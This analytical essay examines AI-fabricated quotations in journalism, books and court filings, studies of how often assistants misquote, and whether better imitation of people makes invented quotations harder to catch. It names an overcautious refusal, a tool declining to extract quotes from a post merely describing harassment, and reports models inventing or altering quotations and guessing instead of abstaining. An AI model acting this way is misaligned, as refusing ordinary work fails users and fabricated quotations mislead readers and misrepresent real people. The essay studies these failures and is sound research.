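In a statement reproduced in *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes*, Edwards said he was in bed with a fever, adding material from Shambaugh's post to an existing draft, when he tried an experimental tool built on Claude Code to extract "relevant verbatim source material". The tool refused because the post described harassment, which its content policy restricted. Edwards then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. In TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*, he says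 he "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version of Shambaugh's words" and failed to check it against the blog.

Edwards's account is the better evidence, since he was there and Shambaugh was guessing, although Edwards also had a reputation to protect. If he is right, ChatGPT had the whole post in its input, so the record wasn't missing, and he hadn't asked for quotations. If ChatGPT replied that Shambaugh was worried about agents publishing personal attacks at scale, that would be a fair summary, and the reporter would have made it false by putting it in quotation marks. But if the reply already had the quotation marks, the model altered or invented the words. Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026) gives the second explanation, attributing the error to "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool". Only the chat log could show whether the quotation marks were in ChatGPT's reply.

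The invented quotations fit Shambaugh's views well. In his next post he worried at length about agents that nobody can trace and false claims that stay online. But his style is much blunter ("One human bad actor could previously ruin a few people's lives at a time"), while the sentences in Ars Technica could have come from a policy briefing. A reader who knew his views but not his writing would have had little reason to doubt the quotations.

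### Peter Vandermeersch's newsletter

Peter Vandermeersch edited the Dutch newspaper NRC, then ran the Irish business of its owner, Mediahuis. In October 2025, as a Mediahuis fellow in "Journalism and Society", he began a newsletter about the state of journalism. Some posts also ran in Mediahuis newspapers.

In early 2026 a Dutch freelancer, Menno van den Bos, became suspicious of a post in Vandermeersch's newsletter about Journalism 2050, a project of the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) and Columbia University's Tow Center. He couldn't find the quotations it attributed to eight commentators anywhere else. He then checked the rest of the newsletter, and NRC published the results in March. *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that there were dozens of false quotations in 15 of 53 articles, and that seven people confirmed they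 had never said what Vandermeersch quoted them as saying. Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch.

One of those he misquoted was Emily Bell, a professor at Columbia. The newsletter quoted her as saying that "the next frontier of journalism is not immersive technology, but immersive understanding". When NRC asked whether she had said this, she replied, "I certainly hope not, because it makes me sound like an idiot". The topic suits Bell, who talks about the future of journalism for a living, but little else about the sentence does. The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026) calls it plausible but inane, and adds that media executives were talking like this long before AI. So the sentence may be a good imitation of people who give speeches about journalism but a poor one of Bell. It resembles the stereotyped answers that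 models give when they know only a person's profession.

Vandermeersch explained the error in *I am admitting my mistake*. He had used ChatGPT, Perplexity and a Google tool to summarise reports, and worked from the summaries without going back to the originals. He says he should have presented the words as paraphrases, and that some reflected his own interpretation. But he also says that language models "produce irresistible quotes you are tempted to use as an author". A writer turning a summary into direct speech is a different error from a model supplying the quotation itself.

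The Irish Times points out that this matters for how to judge him, because failing to verify a quotation is a lesser fault than putting quotation marks around a summary. It also matters for judging the tools, since a tool that summarises a report in its own words has done what the user asked.

Bell rejects the paraphrase explanation in her own case. In CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), she objects that the words "could not have been paraphrased because they did not exist". When she searched for anything similar she might have said, Google's AI Overviews sent her to someone else's speech, which quoted her on a different subject. If she never said anything like the sentence, it was fabricated rather than altered, whoever composed it. The dozens of other quotations may include both fabrications and paraphrases, since a paraphrase needs only a real statement somewhere in the summarised report.

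### The 26 quotations in *The Future of Truth*

Steven Rosenbaum's book was checked far more than a newsletter, with five editorial rounds, more than 4,000 tracked changes, and editors and proofreaders who challenged citations. Five days after it went on sale, Benjamin Mullin, a media reporter at The New York Times, asked for the source of a quotation from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the American military research agency. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, gives a final count of 26 quotations that "didn't hold up under scrutiny". The newspaper had found more than half a dozen in the sections it reviewed. The notes to a November podcast, Harbinger (2026), in *Steven Rosenbaum*, give "about 20" AI-fabricated quotes. The numbers may differ because some of the 26 failed for reasons other than AI fabrication.

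Rosenbaum's faulty quotations had different kinds of errors. The lines he credited to Kara Swisher and to Lisa Feldman Barrett's book appear to be fabrications. Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, did say one line he quoted, but she said it in a 2023 radio interview and he misattributed it to her book *Artificial Unintelligence*. The New York Times found that the opening phrase of a quotation from Lee McIntyre, "a form of ideological supremacy", was accurate but that the rest wasn't verbatim.

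The invented quotations varied just as much in how well they matched the speakers' views. McIntyre could accept the ideas as his own, but Barrett rejected hers on technical grounds that a copy editor was unlikely to know. In her view, the brain receives signals and gives them emotional or social meaning, so there are no "emotional and social signals" for it to integrate.

Some of the false words probably entered during research, when Rosenbaum used AI to organise material and summarise documents. He also used it to refine language, and he believes it "fixed" some quotations during editing. If so, a quotation could have been correct when an editor checked it and wrong by the time the book went to press. He does not say how many of the 26 were real quotations that AI had reworded.

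He explains how the errors got past everyone. The early ones were easy to spot because they came with links that didn't open, false document identifiers or no source at all. Later ones had none of these defects, and he writes that "some of the errors that read cleanly survived."

Rosenbaum has an interest in this version. He has a revised edition on sale, which the essay and the podcast both promote, and errors that nobody could have noticed reflect less badly on an author than errors he didn't look for. He also didn't publish a list of the errors his editors caught, so others can't compare the two groups. Still, he accepts responsibility, and the figure of 26 is much worse for him than the newspaper's. His explanation is also plausible, since an editor would have found nothing to query in the Swisher passage. Looking up each quotation in its source would have caught both the clean errors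 and the clumsy ones.

The essay contains a small example of the confusion it describes. Rosenbaum asked ChatGPT "to clarify OpenAI's position on truth" and printed the answer as a quotation from "ChatGPT, OpenAI". ChatGPT presumably wrote it, but a chatbot's guess at its maker's position is a simulation of OpenAI. The company's actual position has to come from something it has published.

### How often news assistants get quotations wrong

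Individual cases can't show how often models invent quotations, because nobody knows how many accurate quotations there were for each invented one. Broadcasters have measured rates for AI assistants by checking every answer to a fixed set of news questions. The BBC's *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*, from February 2025, covered ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Of the quotations the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% differed from the original or didn't appear in the article.

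The larger study by the BBC, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and its members tested the free versions of the same four assistants in May and June 2025. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports on 2,709 answers to a common set of questions. Direct quotations appeared in 1,053 of the answers, and the journalists found a significant problem with the quotations in 12% of those.

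| Assistant | Answers with a direct quotation | Share with a significant quotation problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 290 | 20% |
| ChatGPT and Perplexity together | 573 | about 11% |
| Copilot | 190 | 4% |
| All four | 1,053 | 12% |

The combined figure for ChatGPT and Perplexity is the total minus the figures for Gemini and Copilot. Copilot did best partly because it quoted less often. Only 28% of its answers had a direct quotation, compared with 46% of Perplexity's. Among all answers, including those without quotations, about 9% of Gemini's and 1% of Copilot's had significant quotation problems.

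It would be wrong to conclude that assistants improved from 13% to 12% between the two studies, because the first figure counts quotations and the second counts answers. An answer with several quotations has several chances to go wrong. If each quotation has a probability e of a significant problem, independently of the others, an answer with k quotations has at least one such problem with probability

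1 − (1 − e)ᵏ.

If each answer had three quotations, an error rate of only 4% per quotation would put at least one error in about 12% of answers (1 − 0.96³). The report doesn't give the number of quotations per answer, so the rate per quotation could be anywhere from a few per cent to about 12%.

Both figures count altered wording and wrong speakers as well as inventions, because the journalists compared each quotation with the source that the assistant cited and checked who had said it. Neither figure therefore measures the share of attributed statements that the speaker never made. Some errors are hard to classify even with the source at hand. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then prime minister of Canada, as calling American tariffs a "stupid trade war". According to Radio-Canada, he had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do". Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid"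 trade war, with only the one word in quotation marks. The assistant probably extended the quotation from there, treating a journalist's paraphrase as Trudeau's words, which is the mistake Edwards and Vandermeersch say they made with a chatbot's paraphrase. The resulting quotation is in character and close to the truth, but Trudeau did not say it.

A small change can also alter the meaning. Perplexity quoted a statement about Turkey in which the criteria for EU membership "remain unmet", but the European Parliament's wording was that they "are not up for negotiation". The Parliament could well have said that the criteria were unmet, but the change turns a rule for every candidate into a verdict on Turkey.

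The assistants refused to answer only 17 of the full set of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, down from 3% in the BBC's first round. An assistant can answer a question and still decline to give a quotation, so this figure doesn't measure how often they declined to quote. It does suggest that they rarely admitted gaps in what they knew.

The figures are also old, since the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o at the time and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, both several generations behind the models of late 2026. The questions included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which ordinary users seldom give. The study still shows that access to the source doesn't guarantee an accurate quotation. All four assistants could search the web, and many of the wrong quotations came with a link to the page that contained the right one.

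### False quotations in court filings

Lawyers have filed many briefs with invented material, even though court rulings are about the easiest texts to quote correctly. Most rulings are public, each has a citation, and the other side's lawyers are paid to find mistakes. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in cases where a party relied on invented material. beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* describes an early version with 121 cases. According to the legal technology company Vaquill, the database had 2,184 cases as of October 10, 2026, including 1,492 from the United States.

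These are cases rather than quotations, and the most common problem is a citation to a ruling that doesn't exist. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records false quotations separately for each case. Its entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case in which lawyers had relied on ChatGPT, lists ten fabricated rulings, seven misrepresented ones and one false quotation. Burton's older analysis, *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, looked at 342 cases from the database and found that nearly 10% combined fake rulings, false quotations and misrepresentations, so the share with any false quotation must be at least that high. If that share still held in October, the database would contain at least about 200 such cases. This is a rough estimate, because the sample is small and comes from a personal project page, and the mix of cases may have changed.

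Invented quotations can get through even after somebody notices them. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), an AFP story, describes a May 2026 order against a lawyer whose clerk had caught fabricated quotations in the first draft of a brief. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reading it. The judge found that seven quotations in the brief were missing from the rulings it cited or misrepresented them, and fined the lawyer $1,000.

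Courts are unusually predictable because they repeat settled rules in nearly the same words for decades. An invented sentence that states a familiar rule will probably look right to any lawyer who knows the field, but the lawyer can look up the case. That makes false quotations from courts easier to catch than those attributed to people like Bell, who would have to search years of talks and podcasts to check a quotation.

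### Why the known cases can't give the true rate

Charlotin warns that the database doesn't track the "necessarily wider" universe of fake citations. It includes a case only if somebody noticed the false material and a court then addressed it in a decision. Inclusion criteria also vary between trackers. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 British cases in October, but that number includes suspected cases. The growth from 121 cases to 2,184 probably reflects a combination, in unknown proportions, of more invented material, more careful judges and more people sending cases to Charlotin.

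The same problem is worse outside the courts. If N invented quotations get into print and readers catch a share d of them, the known number is

K = d × N.

We can't work out the share of invented quotations that readers catch (d) or the total number published (N) from the number of known cases (K) alone. A hundred known cases could come from 125 published ones if readers catch 80%, or from 10,000 if they catch 1%.

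For a single work, d can be high. Rosenbaum paid for a page-by-page correction of his book, so 26 may be close to the full number. Van den Bos went through the whole of Vandermeersch's newsletter, which gives a rate of 28% of posts. But both men were already under suspicion when the thorough checking began, so the 28% figure can't be used to estimate how common false quotations are in newsletters by senior journalists generally.

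Most discoveries depend heavily on the person quoted. Shambaugh found the false quotations by reading the article, as did Mark Sableman and the Electronic Frontier Foundation in the cases described earlier. In the other two cases of 2026, a reporter noticed first, but the evidence became convincing only when the people quoted denied the statements. A false quotation is much less likely to be discovered if the person quoted is dead, doesn't read the language or never sees the article. Discovery doesn't always lead to a correction. Vandermeersch knew that some of his quotations were wrong months before NRC's report, but he left them up.

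People may not recognise a false quotation even when it is attributed to them. In July 2026 the American news programme Democracy Now! read out a viral passage, attributed to the writer Naomi Klein, that accused AI companies of "strip-mining" human creativity and selling it back at a markup. The text was AI-generated and came from a graphic with an AI-generated picture of her. In the programme's correction, transcribed as *Digital Doppelgangers*, Klein says that the passage fooled many of her closest friends and colleagues. "When I first saw it, I thought I had said it," she adds, because she had said very similar things. When she searched for a phrase she had really used, Gemini led her to other AI systems' output as the source of the false quotation.

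Klein's case is the closest fit here, and it was discovered only because the passage had gone viral and she knew her own work well enough to doubt her first impression. A less widely shared passage of the same quality could easily have passed as hers permanently.

This affects what the known cases look like as well as how many there are. Suppose 100 published inventions suit their speakers and 100 don't, and people catch 10% of the first group and 60% of the second. The known cases will then be 10 that fit and 60 that don't, so only one in seven will seem in character, although half of all the published ones are. These numbers are made up, but the real bias is probably in the same direction. Swisher and Bell both complained about how the invented words made them sound. That may be typical of the inventions people catch but not of all the ones models produce.

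Editing has the opposite effect. If Rosenbaum is right that clumsy errors get caught before publication, the invented quotations that reach print fit their supposed speakers better, on average, than the ones models first produce. The known cases have passed through both filters, and correcting for them would require knowing how strong each one is.

Researchers could avoid most of this by picking published articles at random and tracing every quotation in them, much as Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo checked the references in every paper from four computing conferences. Quotations from speeches, books and blogs would be easy to trace. Quotations from interviews would be harder, because the only record may be a reporter's notes, and a speaker who is asked months later may not remember.

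## Whether better models of people make invented statements more convincing

Readers catch some invented quotations, and the rest stay in print as the words of real people. One worry is that more of them will stay there as models improve, because a model that predicts people better can also imitate them better. The argument has three premises:

1. More capable models predict better what a given person would say.
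2. The more closely an invented statement resembles its supposed speaker, the less often readers catch it.
3. The invention rate does not fall fast enough to make up for this.

If all three are true, more false statements survive checking even though the models have become more accurate.

Let i be the invention rate, which is the share of a model's attributed statements that the speaker never made. Let d be the detection rate, which is the share of those inventions that readers or checkers catch. The share of statements that are false and stay uncaught is

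i × (1 − d).

Suppose an older model invents 20 of every 100 quotations and readers catch 15 of them, so 5 survive. A newer model invents only 8, but these sound so much more like the speakers that readers catch only 2, so 6 survive. The newer model is better by any ordinary measure, since 92 of its quotations are real instead of 80, and it still leaves one more false quotation in circulation. In general, the newer model does more damage if

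i₂ × (1 − d₂) > i₁ × (1 − d₁).

The example is hypothetical, and a small change reverses its result. If the newer model had invented 6 quotations and readers had caught the same quarter of them, only 4.5 would have gone unnoticed. The result depends on how far the rates of invention and detection each fall, so knowing that both are falling isn't enough.

### How well models predict individuals

There is a reason in principle to expect the first premise to hold. Pretraining adjusts a model to reduce its average surprise, −log p, at what people wrote next. That average has two parts:

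average surprise = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p).

Here p\* is the true distribution of human text and p is the model's estimate of it. H(p\*) is how unpredictable people would be even to a perfect predictor. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Only the second term can shrink, so a model that does better in pretraining matches human writing more closely. But the average covers every kind of text, so it could fall a long way without the model getting better at predicting what Kara Swisher would write.

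Fine-tuning a model to be a more useful assistant may also undo some of the gain. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, compared base models with fine-tuned assistants on several collections of human conversation. The base models predicted people's remarks better and kept more of the variety in how people talk. Kang blames much of the reported failure of simulated people on researchers who instruct an assistant to play a person. Most users get their quotations from assistants, so the invented statements they see may imitate people slightly less well than a base model's would.

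The most favourable evidence about private individuals comes from digital twins. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes a large project in which Park and colleagues built agents from interviews and surveys with about 1,000 people and tested them on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. People don't answer such questions the same way every time, so the score divides an agent's accuracy by the participants' own consistency when they answered again. The agents scored 86%. According to *Synthetic Personalities*, agents given only the interview scored 83%, compared with 74% for agents given only demographic facts. In economic games, the agents scored only 66%.

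The second project, Twin-2K-500, collected more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 Americans. Its twins predicted 71.7% of new answers correctly. That is 87.7% of the rate at which participants matched their own earlier answers, which implies that participants matched them about 82% of the time. Yet the twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers looked for.

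A model can get high scores like these while having learned little about the person. If most people score near the middle of a scale, a model that gives everybody the middle score will have a low average error without telling anyone apart. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested for this by having models fill in personality questionnaires from people's writing and, separately, from their true personality scores. In many set-ups, the models stayed close to the population average or to their own default answers. The most convincing exception was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so the study provides no evidence that each generation predicts individuals better than the last. Its results are consistent with Peng and colleagues' finding that 500 answers about a person were barely more useful than 14 demographic facts.

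Public figures should be easier to predict, because models are trained on text about them. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) tried to predict how individual members voted. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reports that the predictions had a weighted F1 score of 0.793, where 1 is perfect. Extra information about a politician helped to steer the models, although the models leaned towards the centre-left.

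The voting results fitted earlier research showing that national party is the main influence on how a member votes. A model can therefore predict many members' votes from party alone. Such predictions will be wrong for members who vote against their party, and those are the votes that make news. A vote also has only a few possible values, while a quotation can take any form.

Testing the first premise would require comparing successive models on statements by the same named people, and none of these studies does that. Models predict groups well and predict individuals somewhat better than group information alone would allow, though in some tests the gain is very small. The premise is plausible for someone like Swisher, who has published a great deal, but the case for it is mostly theoretical.

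### Ten questions for Daniel Dennett

In the best-known test of whether readers can recognise an imitation of a particular thinker, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023, *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They had already tried two sizes of GPT-3 on other philosophical writing and, judging by eye, found the larger one impressively better.

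Dennett wrote answers of 40 to 122 words to ten questions about subjects such as free will, consciousness and God. The team then collected four answers to each question from the model. They dropped some that were too short and two for other reasons, but never chose answers for their quality. They made the punctuation uniform and cut the model's answers to about the length of Dennett's. Participants saw all five answers and tried to pick Dennett's without looking anything up.

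| Participants | Number | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% |
| Readers of a philosophy blog | 302 | 48% |
| Ordinary participants | 98 | 24% |
| Pure guessing | – | 20% |

The experts scored 51%, though the researchers had expected at least 80%. Even 51% overstates how often the experts recognised the real answer, because some guesses are right by chance. If an expert recognises the real answer with probability k and otherwise picks at random from the five options, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/5, so a score of 51% implies a k of about 39%.

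The model had composed its answers rather than copying them. In 3,240 words of its output, the team found only 21 strings of six or more words that also appeared in the training texts, and most were stock phrases such as "to fall into the trap of".

On two questions, more experts chose a machine answer than Dennett's own. One was whether we could ever build a robot with beliefs. Dennett replied that smart machines don't have beliefs and that the best way to make a robot with them is still to "have a baby". Five experts chose this answer, while eleven chose a machine answer that said some existing robots may already have beliefs and mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Dennett's answer seemed to conflict with his early work, and he later said he wished he had written one more sentence. The machine answer fit his books better, so a reader who judged by that fit would have rejected Dennett's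 real one.

Some of the experts' successes had little to do with philosophy. They did best on two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, with 80% and 76% correct, partly because Dennett called them "Dave" and "Jerry" while the model almost always used surnames. A better imitator would presumably learn to use those first names too, and if the second premise is right, clues of this kind will disappear.

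GPT-3 is now many generations old, and experts would probably find a current model's answers harder to tell from Dennett's. The test was harder than ordinary reading because participants had to reject four imitations rather than one, but easier because they knew that four of the five answers were fake, while the reader of a book has no such warning.

### Simulated guests on *Question Time*

Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, came closer to how people ordinarily read by not telling participants that AI was involved until the end. They took 520 answers from 112 guests on the BBC debate programme *Question Time* in 2020 and 2021. Half of the guests were politicians, and the others included journalists, business people and doctors. For each answer, GPT-4 Turbo wrote an imitation of about 200 words, using only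 the question and the first paragraph of the guest's Wikipedia article.

A representative sample of 948 members of the British public rated the answers. Those who saw one answer at a time rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers by 0.66 standard deviations, conventionally a medium effect. When participants saw both answers side by side, the difference shrank to 0.22 but still favoured the imitation. In 404 Media's *Scientists Asked AI to Impersonate 112 Public Figures*, Herbold called this "really surprising because that's supposedly hard to fake".

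The participants paid some attention to who was speaking. In a control, the researchers attributed real answers to the wrong guests, and participants rated these clearly less authentic than correctly attributed ones (a difference of 0.46). To be convincing, an invented statement therefore has to suit its speaker at least roughly, which supports the second premise.

Beyond this rough fit, resemblance seems to have mattered little. About half of the imitations differed in content from what the guest had really said, and only about a third were similar. Similarity of content had almost no relation to how authentic people found the imitation (correlation −0.16). Participants also either didn't notice or didn't mind the differences in style. Real guests said things like "I think" far more often, and the model repeated many more words from the question.

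The imitations also scored over 1.2 standard deviations higher for coherence and relevance. Guests on live television wander off the point, while the model's answers stayed on topic. A likely explanation is that people took clear, relevant answers for authentic ones. If so, GPT-4 Turbo's imitations convinced them without a particularly good model of the speakers, and a better one would not have made the imitations much more convincing.

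Readers who know a speaker's work might still be able to spot invented statements if they look closely. Herbold and colleagues found much the same pattern of ratings among participants who were very familiar with the guests, but the group was too small for a firm result. The Dennett experts did beat chance by a wide margin, which suggests that knowledge of the speaker helps.

### Newer tests of who wrote what

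In most of the more recent experiments, readers judge whether a machine wrote a text, not whether a particular person did. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers correctly identified 43.0% of AI-altered posts and 67.3% of human ones. They called the altered posts human about as often as AI, and seem to have assumed a human author unless something looked wrong.

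Some evidence suggests that people find machine-written text harder to detect as models improve. Schwitzgebel and colleagues mention an early study in which people could distinguish news articles by smaller language models from human-written ones fairly well, but did little better than chance with the largest. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites later evidence of the same trend.

But the trend has exceptions. The LinkedIn study used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma, and one of its instructions asked the models not to sound like AI. With that instruction, readers identified 52.6% of Claude's posts and 37.8% of Gemma's as AI-written. Claude is the more capable model, so capability alone doesn't make text harder to spot.

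Readers also differ in how well they detect AI-generated text, and they can learn to do it better. Most people do little better than chance, but *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a study in which people who write with language models every day identified AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers compared pairs of texts, and immediate feedback on each choice taught people to tell them apart. The detection rate could rise as people get used to how models write.

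### Judging a likeness and checking a quotation

In all of these experiments, people judged a text by reading it. Someone who checks a quotation looks for it in a book, a transcript or a recording, and sounding like the speaker doesn't help an invented quotation pass that check.

Most readers check only what looks suspicious. Let s be the probability that an invented quotation arouses suspicion, and h the probability that looking it up exposes it. For a reader who looks up only suspicious quotations,

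d = s × h.

Suppose h is 90%. If better imitation lowers s from 80% to 20%, the detection rate falls from 72% to 18%. For a reader who looks up every quotation, the rate stays at 90% because s no longer matters. The second premise is therefore partly a claim about readers' habits. It fits Steven Rosenbaum's account of his book, in which the errors that read cleanly got past several rounds of editing, but it would not apply to an editor who traced every quotation to its source.

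### How often the newest models guess

The third premise needs figures for how often models invent quotations, measured the same way for each generation. The nearest current figures come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and they concern factual questions. Its test has 3,000 open questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, on law, health, business, the humanities, science and software. None of these subject areas is quotation. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what it calls the hallucination rate as

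wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

This is the share of guesses among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so "guessing rate" is a clearer name. A model with a high guessing rate can still make few errors if it knows most of the answers. The share of all questions it gets wrong is (1 − share correct) × guessing rate.

| Model | Correct | Guessing rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
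|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | second to Claude Fable 5.2 | 59% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% |

The guessing rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the others come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The last column follows from the formula. The 65% for Claude Opus 5.5 follows from its net score of 48, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If GPT-6.2 Astra gets about two thirds of the questions right, it gets about 20% wrong.

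Capability evidently doesn't determine how often a model guesses. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 60 and 59 on the firm's overall index, yet Opus guessed more than four times as often as Gemini when it lacked the answer. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than both and guessed most often. The differences probably reflect how each company trained its models to behave when unsure.

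The trend over time is also mixed. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on an earlier version of the test, the guessing rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while the share of correct answers rose by four points to 63%. By the same formula, wrong answers fell from about 38% of all questions to 19%. OpenAI's own measure of hallucination also fell, from 9.4% to 2%, though Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found that the company had revised both figures on launch day.

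Google's models improved even more. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* gives a guessing rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro. The rate was 38 points lower for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon at 15%. The 4% in the table comes from the revised test, which dropped questions that had become too easy, so the two figures for Argon aren't comparable. Argon's share of correct answers was five points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and it may have declined some questions it could have answered correctly.

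But the newest releases guessed more often than their predecessors. On the revised test, Gemini 4 Carbon answered more questions correctly than Argon but also guessed more, so wrong answers rose from 2% to 5% of all questions. OpenAI's guessing rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

These figures may not carry over to quotations, because a plausible sentence is easier to compose than an answer to an obscure legal question, and a model may be less likely to abstain when the name is familiar. Zhang and colleagues also found that common facts crowd out rare ones more in larger models, which is another reason for caution. But models often have a search tool when people ask them for quotations, which should help if they use it properly.

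### What else a better model would know

The strongest reply to the argument is that it assumes models get better at imitating people while staying just as bad at everything else. A better model of the world includes a better model of Swisher, but also of what she said, where it was recorded, and which of her statements the language model has never seen. In the earlier formula for the chance of an invention, a more capable model could abstain more often when it should (a), recall more of the recorded words (r) and guess correctly more often (p), and each of these changes lowers the invention rate.

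The two skills can improve together, as the reply says, but not necessarily at the same speed. A model can learn how a columnist thinks from everything she has written and apply it to a subject she has never discussed. But it can recall a particular sentence only if that sentence appeared in its training data, usually many times. For anything she said after the training data ended, r is zero. The model is also unlikely to guess a long quotation correctly.

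A checker can look up a quotation quickly if it comes with a reference. But a model that can compose a likely quotation can also compose a likely source for it, such as a podcast on which the speaker often appears. A precise reference makes an invention more likely to be exposed only if somebody checks it, and until then it may make the quotation look more trustworthy.

The best part of the reply is that a model's own probabilities should show whether it is recalling a passage or composing one. When a model recalls a passage, each next word is nearly certain. At 99% per word, a 53-word passage has a probability of about 59%. When it composes a passage, many words have several good alternatives, and at an average of 50% per word, a passage of the same length has a probability of about one in nine thousand trillion. The difference is much smaller for a short stock line, and fine-tuning may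 distort the probabilities, but for long quotations a capable model should have the information it needs to abstain.

*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes a system that abstains on this basis. Digital twins filled in surveys for crowd workers, and a twin passed a question to the real person unless the model gave its answer a probability above 75%. The twins answered 51.1% of the questions, with an average error of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale.

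The same rule would be dangerous if applied to quotations, because the twin's confidence was about what the worker *would* answer. It would let a model invent statements for the people it can predict best, such as a stock line from a politician who had made no statement.

The reply refutes the claim that better models must leave more false quotations behind, but it doesn't show that they will leave fewer. GPT-6.2 Astra has more factual knowledge than almost any other model, yet it guesses on 59% of the questions it can't answer correctly, so more knowledge doesn't automatically make a model abstain more often.

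### When the argument works

The second premise holds, at least for a rough likeness, when readers judge a quotation by how it sounds. It is unclear whether a closer likeness would fool them more often. The first premise is plausible but has little direct evidence for named speakers. The third is the weakest, because guessing rates have fallen sharply in some model releases and risen in others, and the figures aren't about quotations.

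Even if the first two premises are true, the resulting harm is limited. In the worst case, imitations become so good that readers catch none of them. The newer model then leaves i₂ false statements in circulation, compared with i₁ × (1 − d₁) for the older one. So if the invention rate falls by a larger percentage than readers used to catch, fewer false statements survive, however convincing they are. Suppose readers caught 43% of the older model's inventions, the same share as for the AI-altered LinkedIn posts. A 50% fall in the invention rate would then be enough, and OpenAI's wrong answers fell by roughly that much between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

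The argument is therefore weak for casual readers, who already catch few inventions. It is much stronger for experienced editors who look up whatever strikes them as odd. If they used to catch 75% of inventions, the invention rate would have to fall by more than 75% to guarantee an improvement. In the opening example it falls by only 60%, from 20 to 8, which is why the newer model can do worse.

Detection can also fall because false quotations become rarer. In that example, an editor who checks the older model's quotations finds a false one about every fifth time, but with the newer model only every twelfth or thirteenth time. Checking then seems less worthwhile, and a busy editor might reasonably stop. All 8 of the newer model's inventions would then go undetected, compared with 5 from the older model, even if they were no more convincing than before.

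## How training could teach a model to keep simulation and report apart

If editors stop checking quotations because they so rarely find a false one, the model itself has to avoid inventing them. Developers can try to train it to give only a speaker's actual words, or no quotation, when a user asks what the speaker said. It should still produce a good imitation when a user asks for one.

### Four requests about one senator

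Take the senator who has opposed tax rises for twenty years. Suppose a model has learned her much-quoted statement on last year's tax bill but nothing she said about this year's. For either bill, a user can ask the model to imitate her or to report what she said.

| Request | Last year's bill (record known) | This year's bill (record unknown) |
|---|---|---|
| "Write what she might say" | An imaginary speech in her voice that agrees with the position she took | An imaginary speech in her voice, based on her past positions |
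| "What did she say?" | Her recorded words, with the date and occasion | "I can't find a statement from her on this bill" |

Knowing her position on last year's bill should improve that imitation, but only the reports depend on having her actual words. The model produces an in-character fabrication when it answers the bottom-right request for a report with the top-right imitation speech.

To get all four cases right, the model has to work out which kind of answer the user wants and whether it knows her actual words. The request usually makes the first clear. The second depends on what the model remembers. A refusal circuit that responds to names would be little help there, because her name is the same in every case.

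The bottom-right answer can still be useful. After saying that it can't find a statement, the model can describe the senator's record on taxes and offer to write an imaginary statement. This delays a user who only wanted an imitation by a few seconds, but it avoids misleading one who wanted a quotation.

Simulations and reports also need different grading, because only reports have to match a transcript. If a developer gives every answer a single score for general quality, a vivid and characteristic sentence will score well on either request.

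### Why guessing pays

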